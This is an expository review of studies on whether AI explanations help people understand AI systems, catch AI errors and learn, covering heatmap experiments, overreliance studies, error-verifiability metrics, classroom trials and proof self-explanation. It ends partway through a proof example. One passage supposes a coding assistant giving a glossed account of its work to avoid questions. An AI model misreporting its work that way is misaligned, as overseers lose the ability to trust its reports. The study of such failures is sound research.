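Earlier experiments with real image classifiers had found no clear link between an explanation's correctness and its usefulness. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to study examples of a classifier's decisions and then predict new ones. Some saw only the photographs and the decisions, while others also saw heatmaps from one of six methods. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs, then predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new ones without heatmaps.

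How much the heatmaps helped depended on the task. One classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background (snow or grass). After the last session, participants who had seen heatmaps from the Grad-CAM method correctly predicted 84.1% of its decisions, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no heatmaps. In a second task, with leaves from two plant families, three of the six methods gave a smaller but significant improvement. In a third, where the classifier often confused two species of fox, none of the methods helped.

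To measure faithfulness, Colin and colleagues deleted the pixels that each heatmap marked as most important and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. A large fall indicates that the heatmap had found pixels the classifier used. The methods that scored best on this measure were not the most useful to people, and in the husky and leaf tasks some of them were among the least useful.

Their explanation is that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier used, but not which features of that part mattered. If the heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, a viewer can immediately guess the rule. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still does not know whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or colour. In support, the researchers found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is only a correlation across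 three tasks, but it fits the later experiment with curves, where many people with a perfect heatmap still failed to find the rule.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. With everyday photographs, people who saw only the classifier's confidence score were right 72.4% of the time, and those who also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap were right 72.6% of the time. A third group saw a heatmap from software that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture, regardless of the classifier. They were right 72.1% of the time, so the heatmaps that did describe the classifier gave people almost no advantage. Showing people three similar photographs from the training data raised accuracy to 76.1%. On a harder task with dog breeds, none of the explanations improved accuracy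 over the confidence score alone, and the similar photographs made people significantly less accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that three common automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people performed. These scores check whether a heatmap falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, so they measure agreement with a human viewer rather than faithfulness to the model. An accurate heatmap for the husky classifier would fail this check because it would highlight the snow.

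These image studies do not show that correctness is irrelevant. As Baer and colleagues point out, the methods they compared also differed in how cluttered and complex their heatmaps looked, and the differences in correctness were often small. People can also make up for a poor heatmap by looking at the photograph themselves. The experiment with curves removed these complications and did find an effect, but only for fairly large errors. Rejecting a badly unfaithful explanation therefore seems reasonable, but a developer who slightly improves a faithfulness score has little reason to expect users to understand more.

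### Why people overestimate what they understand

People sometimes say they understand an explanation when they don't. In the experiment with curves, 59% of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those whose heatmaps had 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55%, although hardly anyone in these groups could name the rule and nobody predicted well.

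Baer and colleagues then checked whether people who gave higher ratings also predicted better. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, ratings and performance had a weak to moderate correlation, between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the question. In the other groups, the correlation was mostly close to zero. Even with fully correct heatmaps, it appeared only among people who scored at least 80%, and below that score ratings were almost unrelated to performance. This suggests that self-ratings are least informative about the people who most need help, though the subgroups are small and the result is tentative.

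Psychologists have known about this kind of overconfidence for decades. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, which Messeri and Crockett later applied to scientists who use AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives the procedure as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
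2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism and then read an expert's explanation of it.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanations. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice at once when they can't remember a capital city, but they may use a zipper every day without finding out that they can't explain how it works.

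One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that English uses the same words for both. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. When asked about the mechanism, people who have the instructions may then answer the easier question of whether they can use the device. This could also explain some of the high ratings in the experiment with curves, because participants who had learned what to do with the heatmap may have felt they knew how the AI decided.

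*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. It predicts that these illusions will grow as information becomes easier to obtain, which is plausible but not a measured result. The practical lesson from Rozenblit and Keil for anyone who oversees an AI system is to try writing down how the system reaches its decisions before claiming to understand it.

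### Explanations make wrong answers more convincing too

A person can rely on an AI appropriately without understanding all of its workings. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong; accepting wrong output is overreliance. Explanations ought to help, because any argument for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a bad inference, and a reader who finds the error can reject the answer.

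*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) examined whether explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people alone identified fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Almost anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised their scores, and using the AI alone would have raised accuracy further.

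The new study used AI systems that were about as accurate as people, so that blindly agreeing with the AI would not help. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews highlighted influential words or phrases. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, because no system at the time could produce reasonable ones.

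The AI's advice helped, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw its main reasons highlighted reached 88%. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Expert-written highlights did not significantly improve the result either. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people about 5% more accurate when that answer was wrong, perhaps because the AI made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy.

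Today's language models write fluent explanations for almost every answer, without anyone designing a special method. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Participants often agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

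| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| an explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. It also made them more confident and less curious. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

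Explanations could raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching an AI's mistakes, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the harm. Suppose Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment. Without explanations, they would answer correctly in about 63% of cases (0.9 × 67.2 + 0.1 × 21.8). With explanations, they would answer correctly in about 72% of cases but catch only 17% of Theta's mistakes instead of 22%. The experiment did not test a more accurate model, and people might behave differently with one.

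In a smaller preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many of them also misread its explanations, treating its arguments for an answer as at least a partly faithful account of how it had reached that answer. Three participants who knew more about language models strongly rejected this interpretation.

### Giving people something to check

Links to sources worked better than explanations, raising agreement with Theta's right answers and lowering agreement with its wrong ones. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources that AI systems provide. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links and did not click. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more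 likely to click.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent). In one case, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Agreement of 70% is still discouraging, because the texts were short and spotting the contradictions took no special knowledge. Most people evidently accepted the answer without comparing the statements in the explanation.

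Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, interprets both experiments as showing that explanations can add persuasion without helping people tell right from wrong, and describes a source or an inconsistency as "a handle the reader can pull". For example, a coding assistant might report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. A reader can't tell from that sentence alone whether the account is true or a gloss to avoid further questions. If the assistant adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a colleague can open the file and check. Lumbroso offers such cases as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

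*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study from Google DeepMind, compared how well human raters and an AI fact-checked 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in response to users. The AI, which searched the web, judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among several raters reached 80.6%.

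People still helped where the AI's confidence was low. The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

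The researchers then asked what the AI should show the people who check these difficult sentences. They divided raters among ten versions of the task. Raters in one version had no assistance, and those in the other nine saw various combinations of search results, quotations the AI had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

Raters did best overall when they saw only the evidence (search results and quotations) and not the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did about as well as unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, these fuller explanations did not significantly improve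 accuracy. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used a majority vote among raters who saw only the evidence.

Quotations may do less harm when the AI is wrong because raters have to draw their own conclusions from them. Raters did benefit from having the AI find the relevant passage, since search results without selected quotations made no difference. Showing raters one argument for each verdict did not help either, because it prevented overreliance but also removed the benefit when the AI was right.

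By a later round, the raters had had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved their judgement of the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Assistance that helps beginners in a single session may therefore be useless or harmful to people who do the job regularly, and most of the other experiments tested people only once.

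*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Participants who saw passages from a simple text search did about as well as those with the full document, and worked faster. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

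Showing a confidence score instead takes fewer resources, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a limit identified in earlier research. People can use scores to decide how much to trust a group of answers, but if ten answers all have a confidence of 80%, the scores don't help them identify which two are probably wrong.

### When explanations helped people catch errors

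Explanations do not always cause overreliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions, but with explanations from a language model.

| Participants saw the AI's answer and | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| its predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
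| an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations increased agreement with the AI's right answers and helped people recover from wrong ones. Judging by the figures, the AI was right about 60% of the time, so a person who accepted every answer would have scored about 60%. Only the participants with the language model's explanations beat that score. They also rated these explanations the most favourably, so in this case people's opinions matched their performance.

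Part of the reason for the difference from the Theta experiment is likely that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the passage. An explanation of how many people live in Brazil depends on facts that the reader has to look up or trust. There must be another reason too, since Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. Their explanations were at most about two sentences long, so the newer ones may have given readers more information to use. Even in the newer study, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

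### Measuring whether errors are easy to catch

These experiments suggest that developers should measure whether an explanation helps people separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this property error verifiability. They define it as how well a justification (the reasoning or supporting text that accompanies an answer) enables a reader to judge whether the answer is right.

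Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this. If a model is right about 90% of questions, a reader who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time and catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader who sees it without the justification judges it correctly. For each group they calculate how often a reader who does see the justification reaches the correct verdict. The balanced metric is the plain average of these four rates, so each group counts equally, however few answers it contains:

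```
v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_FP + v_TN) / 4

TP  right answer, accepted without the justification
FN  right answer, rejected without the justification
FP  wrong answer, accepted without the justification
TN  wrong answer, rejected without the justification
```

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 90 of them correct. One reader sees the justifications and accepts every answer, while another reads the justifications critically.

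| Group | Answers | Correct verdicts, accepting everything | Correct verdicts, reading critically |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 80 | 80 (100%) | 76 (95%) |
| FN | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) |
| FP | 6 | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| TN | 4 | 0 (0%) | 3 (75%) |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 89 |

On ordinary accuracy, the reader who accepts everything scores 90 and the critical reader scores 89. On the balanced metric, the reader who accepts everything scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, while the critical reader scores (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.725. A score of 1 would mean that readers with the justification always reach the correct verdict.

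Zhu and colleagues mostly used three AI models as readers because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They compared the models' judgements with those of 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-level maths problems and report high agreement, but Cohen's kappa was only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. With so few students, the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

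Making models more accurate did not reliably make their errors easier to catch. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through the stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. One, Tulu, gained up to 56 percentage points in accuracy on school arithmetic problems, while its balanced score barely changed. After its developers trained it on people's preferences between answers, readers became worse at catching its wrong answers. For wrong answers that looked right without a justification, correct verdicts fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suspect that this training made every justification more fluent, including the bad ones.

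Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest balanced scores. This comparison is harder to interpret because a strong model's few mistakes are probably on harder questions. Dividing the answers into four groups adjusts for difficulty only roughly. All seven models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Changing the style of justifications did not consistently help either. The researchers had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in a more professional tone, or in simpler language. On the arithmetic problems, all three changes made errors harder to catch, and simpler language was the worst, lowering the score by up to 0.08. Rewriting the least confident answers to sound uncertain usually raised the score by less than 0.02, because the models were often not uncertain when they were wrong.

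Two methods did work, and both add information that the original justification lacked. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they differed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. It did not work reliably for factual questions, where each claim needs separate checking. For those, a stronger model checked every claim and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. This is consistent with the experiments on people, in which a source or a visible contradiction helped more than another paragraph of argument.

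The metric records only whether the reader's verdict is correct, so a justification can score well without helping anyone understand the answer. If a note marks a claim as false, a reader can reject the answer without knowing what the truth is or where the reasoning went wrong. In the extreme case, a justification could be the single word "correct" or "incorrect" from a perfectly reliable checker. It would score 1, but the reader would learn only whether the answer was right, as they would from Lean's verdict on a proof they had never seen.

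## What do learners retain when an AI gives them correct answers and explanations?

When a reliable checker marks an answer as wrong, a reader can reject that answer, but the mark doesn't help them solve the next problem without the checker. People who study or learn a job with an AI system often have to do this. Suppose a student who can solve four out of ten exercises alone solves nine with a chatbot. The score of nine measures what the student and the chatbot did together. The student may have learned the method and now be able to solve eight alone, or may have copied the answers and still be able to solve only four.

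To measure what students retain, researchers have to test them again without the chatbot, preferably on new problems and after enough time for half-remembered answers to fade. They also need a comparison group that did the same exercises without AI, because people learn something from practice alone. A student whose score rises from four to six after using a chatbot has still learned less than classmates whose scores rose from four to seven without one.

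### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, describes the best-known trial of this kind. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions, the students practised topics that made up about 15% of their mathematics course.

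One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The broadcaster KQED gives the results, each relative to the control group:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam score without AI |
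|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | about the same |

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so missed the practice they needed. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm but produced no extra learning: students with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who worked alone, but did no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were a great success.

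GPT-4 is an old model that sometimes made mistakes in mathematics, and those mistakes could explain part of the lower exam score. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they can also do more of a student's work. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but the versions it discusses are ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which are both old.

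### Fraction problems with the answers supplied

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ruled out inaccurate help as an explanation for these effects by giving GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance. A participant who typed "answer?" immediately got a correct reply.

In the first experiment, one group of adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI, while a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to try alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by asking the AI, so the AI group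 may have contained more of them.

The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems without help at the start and using those problems to decide whom to exclude. Among the remaining 585 participants, the gap was much smaller, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

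Liu and colleagues emphasise that AI made people give up sooner, but their better experiment gives weaker evidence for this than for the fall in performance. The AI group solved roughly 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group 83%, so skipping seems to account for less than half of the overall gap in performance.

They also asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 189 people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 82 who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The other 37, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89%. They had worked under much the same conditions as the control group but scored 12 points higher, probably because people who are good at fractions have less reason to ask for help. The same kind of self-selection may have raised the hint group's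 score, so its advantage over the answer group is not clear evidence that hints help.

### Developers learning a new library

Most adults have met fractions at school, so that trial measured what people lose by not practising a familiar skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, looked at people learning something new. Their 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers. They all used the programming language Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a file to arrive. The experiment had three stages:

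1. Participants did a short warm-up exercise without AI.
2. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. In the first, they wrote a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run. In the second, they wrote a function that retrieves records and copes with missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution.
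3. They took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap of 17 percentage points. The control group scored higher at every level of programming experience.

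The AI group spent about 23 minutes on the tasks and the control group about 25, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison slightly understates the time AI saved, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. But many people in its control group struggled with basic Python, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it for the main study. Much of the time AI saved in the pilot may therefore have come from help with basic Python, which participants were not there to learn.

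Averages hide how differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns:

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
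| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as the control group and were no slower than most other AI users. The two people in the last row, like the four in the first, started by getting the AI to write their code, but then asked about it until they understood it. The groups are too small for the individual percentages to mean much. The split between the top three rows and the bottom three is more convincing, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

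The recordings also suggest that the control group learned more because it ran into more errors. The typical participant without AI had three, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, and people had to understand this to fix them. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the questions about finding bugs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the experiment to support requiring AI developers to explain their work without AI help.

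Some participants pasted the AI's code, while others typed it out by hand. The extra effort of typing took more time, but the two groups did about equally well on the quiz.

Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the tasks, so they did not measure what people remembered later. They also paid a flat fee and told participants to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn a library they might never use again. Many employees work under similar pressure, though. A chat assistant leaves the programmer more to do than the coding agents many companies now use, so people who work with agents may learn even less.

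### Trials in which AI helped people learn

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a benefit from ordinary ChatGPT. In spring 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the students could use AI for this. Everyone then took a short test without AI and came back about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

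Students with access to AI scored 63.5% on the first test, compared with 56.3% for students without it. A week later, the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%. These gains equal 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 SD would lift an average student to about the 58th percentile. Both gains are somewhat uncertain. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding everyone who did reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in 15.

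One likely reason these students benefited, when the programmers and the Turkish students did not, is that they had an incentive to learn. Each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw, whereas Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same. They also had little to gain from finishing early, because they could not leave. Students with and without AI spent about the same time on the work, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside a laboratory may use AI to save time, so the result does not mean that AI will raise learning overall.

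How students used the AI seems to have mattered here too. Most users had it explain things to them, but about six people mainly had it write their essay. Graders scored these essays 1.5 SD above the control group's. When the same people wrote alone a week later, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's, though there were too few of them to tell whether they had learned less than the others.

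Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised studies that compared students who had AI with students who did not and tested both without help. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The results vary a great deal, as this selection shows:

| Learners and subject | AI help | Unaided score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school students, mathematics | plain GPT-4 | −0.19 SD |
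| | tutor that gives hints | −0.01 SD |
| Pupils in Sierra Leone, mathematics | Gemini's Guided Learning, used in lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 SD |
| Secondary students in Nigeria, English | chatbot in teacher-guided sessions | +0.24 SD |
| University students in Munich, programming | ChatGPT | −0.01 SD |
| | tutor that guides students step by step | −0.07 SD |
| University students in Nottingham, Esperanto | ChatGPT | +0.04 SD |
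| | ChatGPT with written advice on using it to learn | −0.12 SD |
| University students in Berlin, economics | AI tutor throughout | +0.34 SD |
| | AI tutor only after ten minutes of reading | +0.13 SD |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | AI assistant | +0.09 SD |
| | AI assistant with a structured way of prompting it | +0.86 SD |

The harm that Bastani and colleagues found is real but not typical. Plain access to a chatbot has more often made little difference, and some well-organised programmes have helped. The trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria are the most encouraging because they were fairly large and took place in schools, with teachers involved.

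In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) tested transfer more directly, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from LearnLM, a model Google trained for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. Because every pupil had a tutor of some kind, the trial cannot show how much they would have learned alone.

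Explaining is only part of a tutor's job. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, an algorithm chose the next problem for some students based on how they were doing, including how they had used an AI tutor. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, these students scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence of problems.

The evidence on whether an AI should withhold answers is mixed. A learner who can't get an answer may work it out, but may also stay stuck. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool, which avoids self-selection. In four, steering people away from copying answers raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In Munich and Nottingham it did not, although the advice in Nottingham did reduce how many questions students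 pasted into ChatGPT. In Berlin, making students read alone before they could use the tutor seems, if anything, to have reduced its benefit.

### Essay writing and brain activity

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and were the worst at quoting from their own essays. In a final session, some participants swapped conditions, and those who no longer had ChatGPT did not fully catch up. The researchers called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

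The final session had only 18 people, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Commentary on Kosmyna…* that the design needed about 159 participants. They also note that the original paper reports one of the quotation results in opposite directions in different places. People who used a search engine quoted just as well as those with no tools, which they point out counts against the idea that any outside help builds up cognitive debt. Most importantly for learning, quoting a sentence is a poor test of understanding. The original researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been more informative, but did not report the answers. People remembering less of a text they did not write is to be expected, and the study adds little to the trials that tested what people had learned.

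### How to learn from a correct proof

Most of the trials with AI changed both the help people received and the work they did themselves. Research on how students read mathematical proofs can separate these effects more clearly, because it can keep the text the same while changing how students read it.

Lecturers have often tried to improve the text of proofs, for example with e-Proofs, which are slides that highlight parts of a proof in turn while a recorded lecturer explains them. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) describes an experiment in which students who studied an e-Proof later remembered less than students who spent the same time on the proof alone. The commentary was correct and relevant, but it may have spared students the work of explaining the proof to themselves.

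Hodds and colleagues therefore trained students to read proofs better instead of changing the proofs. In the training, which takes about 20 minutes, students learn to stop at each line, identify its main idea, and explain it using earlier lines or things they already know. They then go through an example and practise on a proof. According to Loughborough University's guide to the booklet, students also learn to distinguish explaining a line from paraphrasing it or merely noting whether it makes sense.

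Here is a proof that there is no smallest positive number: "Suppose there were one, and call it r. Now consider r/2, which is positive and smaller than r, so r was not the smallest." A student who reaches "consider r/2" might think "so we halve r", which is a paraphrase, or "OK, I follow that", which is monitoring. A self-explanation would give the reason for the step, which the proof doesn't include and the student has to supply: "we need a positive number below r to contradict the assumption, and half of r will always do".

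In the first experiment, half of 76 mathematics undergraduates received the training, and the other half read about the history of right-angled triangles. They all then studied a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, commented on it line by line, and took a comprehension test with the proof still in front of them. Trained students gave about twice as many real explanations, 11.5 on average against 5.8. They scored 18.2 out of 28 on the test, while the others scored 14.2, a difference of 0.95 SD. Spending longer on the proof did not explain the difference in scores.

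In an eye-tracking experiment with 28 other students, those who received the training moved their eyes between lines more often afterwards, as if looking for connections, and looked longer at each point. They scored 7.56 out of 10 on a comprehension test, compared with 5.56 for the control group, even though nobody had asked them to explain anything aloud.

The last experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures. Students spent 15 minutes on either the training booklet or one on time management, then read a proof and answered questions. The trained group scored 0.41 SD higher. Twenty days later, with no further training, they read a different proof and still scored 0.35 SD higher. Because the second proof was new to them, they had kept a way of reading that they could apply to other proofs. The effect was less than half as large as in the laboratory, but still worthwhile for 15 minutes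 of training.

These experiments are the best evidence that learners gain from producing the reasons themselves, because they assigned the training at random and gave both groups the same correct proof. The same mechanism would explain much of the AI results. The programmers who fixed their own errors had to work out why the code had failed, while those who asked the assistant to fix them did not. It would also explain why typing out the AI's code did not help, since a person can copy a line without giving any reason for it.

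Learners do not have to produce every reason unaided, however. Hodds and colleagues cite a study in which children who were already being taught a concept well gained nothing more from prompts to explain it. Self-explanations can also be wrong. Alexander Renkl proposed letting learners explain as much as they can and giving them an explanation when they get stuck. A chatbot is well suited to this if the learner tries first.

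Proofs may also be unusually good material for self-explanation. Each claim follows from earlier ones or from known results, so a competent reader who looks for a reason can usually find it and check it. But many sentences in a biology textbook report facts that nobody could deduce from the rest of the page. A reader who invents a plausible reason for such a fact may feel that they understand it better, but can't tell from the text alone whether the reason is true.

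## How can comprehension be measured?

Students who explain a proof to themselves line by line may get some of the reasons wrong, so their teachers need an outside check on their understanding. Mathematicians rarely have a good one. *Comparative Judgment and Proof* (Davies, 2019) describes interviews in which Keith Weber asked nine mathematicians how they assess students' understanding of proofs. Five said they set a theorem similar to one from the course, two asked students to reproduce a proof, and two did not assess it. Those who did assess it admitted that their methods were inadequate. A student can reproduce a proof from memory, and can often prove a similar theorem by changing a few symbols.

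Other tests have shortcuts too. What a test can detect depends on the task it sets the reader and whether someone could complete that task without understanding the explanation.

### Seven kinds of question about a proof

In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) divide proof comprehension into seven aspects, which they drew from earlier research and interviews with mathematicians. Three concern single statements or a few neighbouring ones: the meaning of terms, the logical status of statements, and the justification of claims. The other four concern the proof as a whole: summarising it, dividing it into components, transferring its method, and illustrating it with examples.

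A short proof that there are infinitely many primes can show how this works:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many primes, and list them all as p₁, p₂, …, pₖ.
2. Let n = p₁p₂…pₖ + 1.
3. Since n is greater than 1, some prime q divides it.
4. The list contains every prime, so q is on it and divides p₁p₂…pₖ.
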